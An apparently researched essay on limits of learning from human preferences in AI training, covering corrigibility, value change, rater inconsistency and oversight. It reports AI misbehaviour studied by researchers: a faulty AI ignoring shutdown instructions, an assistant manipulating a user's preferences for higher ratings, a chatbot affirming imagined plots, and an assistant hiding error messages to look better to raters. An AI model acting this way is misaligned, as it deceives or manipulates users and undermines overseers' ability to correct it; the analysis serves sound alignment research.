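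Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey. A faulty AI may learn from the instruction which case it is in, but it would go ahead in both. When Carey instead hard-codes the AI to obey, the human can ask for the safe action, shut the AI down if it does anything else, and expect an average of 0.9. This protection fails if a faulty AI can avoid the point where the human can stop it. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

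A system can also be wrong about how to read people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. To build the shape she wants, the human must place her next block at the side. The robot thinks another shape is more likely, and for that shape the block could equally well go at the side or on top. If the robot gives her shape a probability of 25%, a block at the side raises this only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. If she places the block on top, she rules out her own shape. When the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move of hers will correct it, even if it assumes that she never makes a mistake.

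The mistake is to assume that she acts as if she were alone. A robot that knew she was trying to communicate could reason that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top, where it fits only that shape. A block at the side would then show which shape she wants, whatever the robot believed before.

In these cases, developers can make their own estimate of what feedback is worth. In the last row of the table, feedback is worth −1.9 to a robot that is 99% sure. Suppose its developers have found that robots this confident are right only 70% of the time. By their estimate, feedback from the same fallible human is worth 10 × (1 − 0.7 − 0.2), or +1. Further learning may therefore remove the robot's reason to defer while the developers still have a good reason to make it defer. They can't rely on its uncertainty to make it defer, and a standard reward model doesn't represent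 uncertainty about what people want, since it gives each answer a single score.

### Would a perfect predictor still need to ask?

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in a post on joint human and AI oversight of AI systems that people will probably always need to confirm that these systems act in accordance with human values. They say that human values keep evolving, and that humans are "definitionally more accurate than non-humans" about them. They doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

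Charlie Steiner disagreed in a comment. He pointed out that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answer when asked about it in more general terms, so their answers can't be treated as accurate by definition. He also expects AI to become able to predict how people will behave in new situations. Safety plans that depend on AI not knowing this would then fail.

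Sophie Bridgers accepted that people can be inaccurate about their own values, especially under time pressure or without relevant knowledge. But she claimed that humans are the source of information about human values, however hard it may be to elicit. In her view, if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. She suggested that trained people could deliberate over a series of questions, have an AI turn their answers into a draft constitution, and then criticise the draft. Steiner replied that a committee is a physical system, so an AI that could predict it accurately wouldn't need it to meet. He also thought a real committee would be easier to manipulate. Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate.

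Her claim about the source of the information holds even if a system can predict people's preferences perfectly, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to ask them. For example, what a woman wants for dinner depends on her, but her husband of 30 years may know without asking.

The need to check is a better reason, because developers can't assume that a predictor is perfect. Checking might not take many people, though. If 300 real answers to randomly chosen questions all matched the predictions, developers could be about 95% confident that the error rate on questions of that kind was below 1%. They would have to keep sampling, because the result wouldn't cover new kinds of question or a system that behaved differently once it was no longer being tested. Bridgers allows that human input could become more limited after a system had passed such tests.

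Steiner's first point is also a problem for his second. If people answer a question one way when it mentions freedom and another way when it mentions safety, a perfect predictor will predict both answers, but this doesn't determine which one to act on. Steiner wants AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency. Somebody has to decide what counts as robust, and they can't do that just by predicting what people will say.

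### Values that change, and values that AI changes

Bridgers's other reason for continuing to ask was that values evolve. A good enough predictor could foresee those changes, but it would still have to choose between a person's earlier and later values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Even if the assistant had predicted both requests, it would have to decide which one to follow.

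The choice is harder when the assistant can affect what people come to want. In another of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He rates the first exposure −100 and each later one +100, so an AI that maximises his ratings as he gives them gains from converting him if it looks at least three steps ahead. What Bob will want depends on what the AI does, so there is no single answer for the AI to predict.

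Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if developers had first recorded them after he became a conspiracy theorist, the AI would have a reason to keep him one. New ratings might not help, since he would ask for more of the same. Original preferences can also lead people into lives they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

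Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. One uses the person's final judgement of everything that has happened, which they think resembles standard RLHF, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This rule rewards an AI for winning people over by any means. A more cautious rule allows only policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as having the AI do nothing. For Bob, the only such policy is to do nothing. They find that each of the eight rules either risks influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

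This analysis assumes that the AI already knows what people want at each stage and how its actions would change them, so even perfect prediction would not solve the problem. Neither would more feedback if it came only from people the system had already influenced. Developers could ask people in advance what kinds of influence they would accept, but people's views on that can change too, and somebody would have to decide when an earlier answer should still apply after a person has changed their mind.

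### A predicted vote

If a polling company could predict every vote in an election, officials would still have to hold the election, because a forecast gives the winner no right to take office. Consent works similarly. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still wrongs him if he is awake and she operates without asking. She needs his permission, even though she would learn nothing new from his answer.

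Doctors act on predicted consent when a patient is unconscious because they can't ask him, and they are expected to ask once he wakes up. A developer who skips a public panel to save money could ask, so it doesn't have this excuse. A vote is worth holding even when everyone knows what the result will be. Until people vote, they are free to refuse or to choose differently, and a prediction that they won't use this freedom doesn't entitle anyone to take it away.

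This reason for asking people holds even if a system can predict their answers perfectly, but it applies only where the people being asked have a right to decide. A system violates nobody's rights by predicting which of two poems a paid rater would prefer, or whether a doctor would call some fasting advice dangerous. But a panel with the right to decide how much risk a chatbot should help adults take still has to meet, just as Rawls's fair bets actually have to be made. Few paid raters have such a right, so the argument applies to only a small part of the feedback that companies collect.

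## What do preferences leave out of values?

Few raters have a right to decide how an AI system behaves, so most ratings matter only as evidence, for example of what people value or what is good for them. They would be poor evidence if raters had no settled preferences or reported them carelessly. But even if every rater had stable preferences and reported them accurately, developers could learn which of any two answers each rater prefers and might still know little about what raters value.

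Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the name preferentism for the family of views on which preferences are enough. They set it out as four theses:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a numerical function can represent.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, the average value of such a function weighted by probability, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
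- An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

A researcher can hold some of these assumptions without the others, but anyone who thinks standard RLHF alone produces an aligned model is probably relying on most of them.

### How common is the assumption?

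In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what researchers mean by "values". They began with four heavily cited papers, including the InstructGPT paper and Christiano and colleagues' work on video clips, and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They ranked these by citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members then scored each paper on 13 questions, such as whether it defined values and whether it treated them as preferences or as principles.

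By one count, 79% of the papers reviewed neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% used principles. About 91% did not specify which group's values they meant.

The readers often disagreed. Two readers gave the same answer 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement because many papers had the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22 on this question. It was 0.47 on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70%.

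The way Smart and colleagues chose papers also pushed the result upwards, because a paper that cites the founding work on learning from human preferences is likely to use preferences. They acknowledge that their sample is small for such a large literature and don't claim it is complete. The sample also stops in 2024, and developers have since made more use of written principles. The 82% is therefore good evidence about well-known research in the RLHF tradition, but weak evidence about how companies train models now.

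### Reasons that a ranking drops

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a rare drug. The chatbot produces two answers: a single line admitting that it doesn't know, and three paragraphs containing a made-up figure. Two raters choose the first answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. The preference data records their choices identically, without their reasons. If the chatbot later has to choose between a long honest answer and a short invented one, these records don't show which to prefer, although either rater could have explained the earlier choice in a few words.

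Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. Honesty, health and humour are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. People form their preferences from such concepts, so developers who know only the preferences will have trouble predicting what people would endorse in a new situation.

One more comparison, between the long honest answer and the short invented one, would resolve this ambiguity, but answers differ in a great many ways, and new situations bring new differences. The reward model is itself a language model, so it starts with some grasp of what "honest" means. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. A reward model might therefore learn to score answers for the right reason. But its training loss depends only on how well it predicts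 choices, so the loss is no lower for the right reason than for a wrong one that predicts the same choices.

### Goods with no common scale

Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two options and still not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this case to show why a single number can fail to represent what a person wants.

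The standard philosophical test for such cases is to improve one option slightly. Let S be staying, M moving, and M+ moving with an extra $100. She prefers M+ to M. If S and M were exactly equal for her, she should also prefer M+ to S, but she is as torn as before. No score r can represent all these preferences. Having no preference between S and M would require r(S) = r(M), and having none between S and M+ would require r(S) = r(M+). Then r(M) would equal r(M+), although she prefers M+ to M.

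Some decision theorists would call her irrational because she might swap M+ for S, since she prefers neither, then swap S for M for the same reason, and end up $100 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, so after trading away M+ she would refuse M. With that rule, the gaps in her preferences do her no harm, and an AI system that filled them in would be making decisions she had not made herself.

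Forcing raters to choose hides such gaps. Suppose 55% of raters pick an answer that recommends moving over one that recommends staying, because they have to pick one. By the rule for optimisation pressure, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often and was trained at strength 10 would recommend moving 88% of the time.

This problem is less serious if the raters can choose a better answer. They are comparing pieces of advice, not countries, and might all prefer an answer that explains what is at stake and leaves the decision to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would answer that way. They also accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade quality against cost.

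### Which preferences are worth satisfying?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern only whether preferences are consistent with one another. A man who ranks every plan by how thoroughly it would ruin his brother can meet all of these conditions, and he could use expected utility theory to choose between the plans. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the theory gives no guidance on which preferences people should have, for example on how much to value the lives of animals or whether a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

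Some preferences are suspect because of how people came to have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox's welfare consists in getting what it prefers, it loses nothing by going without. Elster objected that the fox's preference can't justify keeping the grapes out of reach, because it formed that preference only when it couldn't reach them.

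The philosopher Martha Nussbaum found the same pattern among poor women in India. One of them, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln for decades. Men earned more and could be promoted to better work, but she did not complain because she thought this was how things were. If a chatbot advised Jayamma to demand equal pay, she might well rate the answer poorly. Her rating could be sincere and accurately reflect a stable preference, but a developer who trained on it would help keep her wages low.

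Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, including people who have not asked for them. But outsiders could use this reasoning to dismiss any preference they dislike as the product of deprivation. To an outsider, a monk's contentment with very little may look much like Jayamma's. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know how each came to want so little and what else each could have chosen, and ratings don't include that information.

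### One ranking with too many jobs

A person's preference can also depart from her welfare because she cares about something else. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, complained that economists used a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour.

His argument depends on three kinds of motive, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A shopper might turn down a cheap shirt made in a sweatshop. If the thought of the workers would spoil the shirt for her, she is acting from sympathy, and refusing it makes her better off. If she would enjoy the shirt just as much but thinks it wrong to buy it, she is acting from commitment, and her choice goes against her welfare.

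Defenders of preferentism can define preference broadly enough to include commitments, so that the shopper prefers, all things considered, not to buy the shirt. This describes her choice correctly, but satisfying her preferences is no longer the same as making her better off. The narrow definition keeps the link with welfare but misdescribes her choice. Sen thought we should replace a single ranking with a richer structure that included rankings of rankings. A person could then rank the preferences she acts on below the ones she wishes she acted on, much as Lewis's smoker desires a cigarette but would rather not desire one.

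Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a confusion in preference data between what people would enjoy and what they think should be done. If a company asked users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories, most might say yes, but that would not mean they thought the company should build one.

Hausman and McPherson observe in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. If preferences are not the same as welfare, developers need some other reason to satisfy them. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman argues that the best reason for policy to respond to preferences is that they are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit people. When they are not, he sees little reason to satisfy them.

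On Hausman's account, how well a rating indicates welfare depends on who gives it and what it is about. A woman choosing her own groceries usually knows what she likes and soon finds out if she was wrong. A contractor who compares two answers to a stranger's question about a mole is not choosing for himself, may know little medicine, and never learns what happened. Anyone who relies on Hausman's account also needs some other way to tell how well people are doing, in order to show that a kind of preference is reliable evidence of welfare.

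### What would people want if they knew more?

The usual solution is to count only informed preferences. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from his true preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for making a choice. The man who clicked on the reassuring answer about his mole had a manifest preference for reassurance, but if the mole was cancerous, his true preference was almost certainly for the advice to see a doctor.

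The man who wants to ruin his brother might still want to if he were better informed. Harsanyi dealt with such cases by excluding antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy. Excluding them requires a separate moral judgement, which can't be derived from information about what people want.

The philosopher Peter Railton asked instead what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. This distinction matters because the two selves have different needs. A man who knew everything about moles wouldn't need anyone to explain a biopsy to him, but he would want his ignorant self to get that explanation.

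Philosophers disagree about how welfare relates to informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories on which welfare consists in satisfying these preferences from accounts, like Hausman's, on which preferences are only evidence of welfare. A developer has much the same practical task on either view, which is to find out what people's informed preferences are.

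A quick comparison can't always capture an informed preference. Christiano and colleagues' raters could recognise a better attempt at a backflip in five seconds because everything that mattered was on the screen. To state an informed preference between two answers about a mole, a rater would need the result of an examination and some idea of what would happen after each piece of advice, and more time alone would not supply these facts.

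Developers could ask hypothetical questions instead, such as which answer a rater would prefer if one of his beliefs turned out to be false. *Position* calls this an improvement, but only a partial one, because the rater's existing beliefs can still distort his reply. A model could also try to predict informed preferences. Nobody is fully informed, so developers could test its predictions only in part, for example by telling people more and seeing how their answers changed.

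Even perfect information would not settle whether an assistant should serve a person's earlier or later values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people sometimes change their values by choice or gradual drift, without learning anything, so neither set of values is necessarily better informed.

### What users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, provides large-scale evidence that approval can diverge from people's interests. The researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might disempower a user by encouraging false beliefs about the world, taking over the user's moral judgements, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to express the user's own values.

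Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these conversations, Claude told users they were right about elaborate plots against them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. Human ratings of a test set were within one level of the model's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient measure of agreement because the scale had only four levels.

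Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe level received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, and this held across subjects.

Ratings differed more when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values gave one much less often than average. These users had often expressed regret, as had some people who sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Approval seems to have fallen when people noticed that something had gone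 wrong, and someone who has come to believe in an imaginary plot doesn't notice that the belief is false.

The study can't show that the risky advice caused the high ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply, and the users who leave ratings may not be typical. A conversation can also carry a risk of disempowerment without harming the user. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may still be glad of the help on reflection, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a robust desire to defer.

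They also tested whether a reward model would pass on users' apparent preference for disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Their grader was noisy and the prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that this reward model neither simply reproduced users' ratings nor reliably steered Claude away from replies that risked disempowering people.

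### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers aim for the standards that suit an AI system's role instead of aiming for preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should meet the ideal of a good assistant. It would not assume it knows what the user wants, and it might put the user's values ahead of an immediate request. It could try to talk an angry person out of revenge and could refuse to take part.

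The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards, and the majority would not always win. Copyright holders, for instance, might be able to veto a chatbot that copied their stories, no matter how many readers wanted it. This is less of a change from current practice than it sounds, because raters whom a company asks for the most helpful or truthful answer are already judging answers against a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to describe these judgements as preferences that the AI should satisfy.

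Negotiation can also produce bad norms, even when the process is legitimate. *Position* cites a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. Supporters of negotiated norms could answer that the people who have to pay the bribes can reasonably reject a standard that permits bribery. That is a good answer, but somebody then has to decide which objections are reasonable, and counting the negotiators' preferences won't settle that.

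### Recording people's reasons

Another proposal records what people consider important when they judge a response, which a ranking leaves out. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. The chatbot turned each person's replies into a card describing what that person thought was important to pay attention to in that situation. Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. These judgements link the cards into a network called a moral graph, and the values that most people consider wiser guide the model.

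Interviewing raters about their values would separate the rater who chose an answer for its honesty from the one who chose it for its length. In one study that used a chatbot to interview people about their values, about 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well. That is encouraging, but it is another measure of approval and doesn't show that the values ranked highest are wise. The chatbot may also have suggested answers to participants.

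In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman and colleagues apply the idea to institutions as well as AI. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that neither rankings nor unstructured text represents values well enough, and that AI training needs richer, more structured models of them.

### A floor of objective standards

*Position* proposes standards that don't depend on what people prefer. An AI system would aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values within those limits, and it would refuse a request if it couldn't otherwise stay within them.

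Each standard can be checked against something other than raters' preferences. Developers could test accuracy by scoring forecasts, competence by seeing whether a business plan led to a business, and honesty by comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities. Lawfulness means respect for predictable rules that apply to everyone, and researchers can assess it without asking whether people like the rules. Honesty is a limit on how a system pursues its goals, not one goal among several, because lies can have good results. A patient may take a medicine more regularly if a chatbot exaggerates how well it works, and a system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to exaggerate.

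These checks would catch many answers that please a rater but are wrong, though they help less with disagreements about values. *Position* reports that parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and that about 30% of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary. An accurate and honest chatbot would tell a parent about the evidence of harm. If the parent accepted the risk and still asked for advice on smacking, none of the four standards would clearly rule out giving it. *Position* allows for further safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, but deciding which answers are too harmful requires a value judgement.

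Defining competence also brings preferences back in. Advice about education might raise a student's income, independence or involvement in civic life. *Position* uses the user's goal to determine which of these to measure, so the choice still depends on what the user wants.

### Asking people again

Defenders of preferentism can reply that every replacement for preferences still has to get its content from people. Negotiators have to say which norms they would accept. Participants in a moral graph compare two values and pick the wiser, which is a preference between values. *Position* justifies even the objective floor partly by what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to encounter, which is very close to an informed preference. On this view, the critics have shown that developers ask people the wrong questions, but have not found anything better than preferences.

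Much of this is right, but people's answers can be indispensable without being the target. A doctor has to ask where it hurts, but she aims to treat the illness, not to stop the patient from reporting pain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly treat the preferences developers collect as evidence of what people really care about. On this view, a biopsy result can outweigh the click of the man with the mole, whereas if the aim were to satisfy the preference he expressed, the reassuring answer would have succeeded as soon as he clicked on it.

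A defender who counts only informed preferences would also want the biopsy result. The remaining disagreement is about whether anything beyond what people would want under the best conditions could make an answer good. Lewis's theory of value tried to settle this question. Developers can start recording why raters chose an answer and finding out what happened to the people who followed it before the question is settled.

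## Do raters' answers express real and informed judgements?

Recording why a rater chose an answer is useful only if the rater had a reason. Some raters have no view about the answers and pick one because the task requires a choice. Others have a clear view but lack the time, information or skill to tell whether an answer is good. In both cases, the developer receives a click that looks the same as a considered judgement.

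### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answers poorly predicted the later ones, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion to report. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically change a survey's results.

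Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings used in AI training have the same fault. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot, an idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic. Someone who has never thought about a choice builds a view from whatever comes to mind, so small changes to the question can change the answer. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

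Raters with firm views may also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. They may then disagree about which answer is more helpful without disagreeing about what matters.

| What lies behind the answer | How to detect it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Ask the same person the same question on another day | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
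| A preference constructed on the spot | Reword the question without changing its meaning | Improve the question and treat the answer with caution |
| A different reading of "helpful" | Interview raters, or look for items that one group answers unusually, given its other answers | Rewrite the instructions |

Repeating a question doesn't reveal that a rater interprets it differently, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer every time. Most preference datasets don't even allow checks for consistency, since the same person rarely rates the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers repeat a small share of their questions, which would cost far less than repeating them all.

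### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Two datasets contain enough repetition to check whether people rate consistently. PRISM holds people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms holds their scores, from 0 to 100, for how harmful a request to a chatbot is. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar requests that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By that measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

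The 36% is probably too high. The PluriHarms data cover 100 raters but only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, so raters who scored them differently may have been right to. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a request for the same help in different technical language.

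The researchers looked at 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave clearly different scores to identical answers to the same request. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more seemed to be mistakes in the task, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled. One rater scored a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

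The researchers classed every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, as a non-attitude, largely because of how they defined the term. They called an inconsistent score a non-attitude if the content gave nobody a reason to have a preference, and a constructed preference if people could reasonably react to the content in different ways. The rater who gave a greeting three different scores shows that some ratings are close to meaningless, but a chatbot's choice of greeting matters little. The reactor example is more worrying, because a developer might use such scores to teach a model what to refuse.

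### Removing the inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, inconsistent raters' errors did not cancel out, as they would tend to if the raters were only careless. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. They also report in their summary that the removal moved average ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. But in their detailed results, 13 points is how much higher the more consistent half of the raters scored harm than the less consistent half. If the two halves gave equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

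More inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient, with a strong correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. Part of this correlation may come from the scale itself. A rater who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points, so he will look consistent whether or not he has thought about the requests. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove people with lenient views as well as people with no views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

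Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters when they recruit, because raters' demographic background, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The researchers also reject inattention as an explanation, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

### Is a weak preference good enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues limit their concern to value-laden or ambiguous judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. A rater who sees one simulated robot land its backflip and another fall over has a clear preference.

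Defenders of current practice can reasonably reply that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can represent as a modest gap in score. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable, but they object that the same 75% could come from raters with no preference, or from a feature that the model shouldn't learn, such as the order in which the answers appeared.

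Answers from raters who have no opinion do more damage when they lean the same way. Suppose half the raters have no opinion and 90% of the other half prefer A. If those without an opinion choose at random, A still wins 70% of the comparisons, though the score gap shrinks from ln 9, or about 2.2, to about 0.85. If they all pick the answer on the left, and B is always on the left, A wins only 45%, and training will favour an answer that nine in ten people with an opinion rejected. Developers can fix this by shuffling the order, but shuffling can't remove a bias towards certain wording, because the wording is part of what raters are judging.

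Statisticians can also estimate which raters to trust. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has a true preference, which may be a tie, and estimates how often each rater reports it correctly. The method alternates between guessing the true preferences from the raters' answers and re-estimating their reliability from those guesses. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training.

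This method helps with random errors, but it assumes that the ratings express real opinions, which is the point in dispute. Huang and colleagues say that the "true preference" is only a statistical summary and need not be the single correct answer. Yet the method will compute a "true preference" even if none of the raters had an opinion. It also measures raters' reliability by their agreement with the inferred answer, so someone who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way may look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that a more elaborate model of noise can't replace finding out what kind of answer each rating is.

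### When the form of the question changes the answer

Slovic's point that scores can contradict choices also applies to chatbot answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, either by scoring each answer from 1 to 7 or by choosing the better of two answers, with ties allowed. The scores and the direct choices gave different results in 59% of 500 comparisons.

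In most of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of all comparisons, which isn't surprising on a scale with only seven points. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14%. Both methods produced a winner in only 41.5% of comparisons, and in about a third of those the winners differed. Some of the conflict may be ordinary disagreement between people, since one person's choice matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time. The answers in conflicting cases also tended to be closer in quality, which fits the view that people judge clear differences reliably.

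The form of the question also affected which training method seemed to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the picked answers with a rival model's, the reward model trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by about 11 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by about 5. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were about 4 points with the choice-trained model and 5 with the score-trained one. Alpaca is obsolete, but a developer who tests a model with the same kind of question used to train it could still mistake a match in format for an improvement.

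### Ratings that depend on what the rater expects

Raters can have sensible reasons for changing a rating that have nothing to do with the behaviour they are shown. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who believes the car will drive perfectly after training should prefer the clip of the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to be slightly clumsy, it will drive off the cliff as a result of that preference.

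To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, they showed people pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, one faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen neither. After they excluded inattentive participants, each group had 46 people.

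People who had seen a video of the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen a video of good driving. The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. This is modest evidence that ratings partly depend on what people expect the machine to do.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an AI's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour. In their simulations, accurate beliefs about the AI usually led to better training. But when 10% of a simulated agent's moves were random, raters who assumed it made no errors got better results than raters who knew about the random moves.

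### What the rater can't see

Raters with settled preferences and accurate expectations can still misjudge what they see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 simulation in which people watched video of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the camera and the ball, but the raters rewarded it because it seemed to be holding the ball. They were right to want the ball grasped, and asking them again would have produced the same mistake.

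*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in such cases. In its model, the AI knows everything that happens, but the rater sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best on average given that belief. Training then rewards the AI for how good its behaviour looks to the rater.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0, and installation succeeds half the time. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or failed and hid the error. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid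 an error, so she values an empty log at 0.1 × −8, or −0.8.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 1 | 4.6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.8 |

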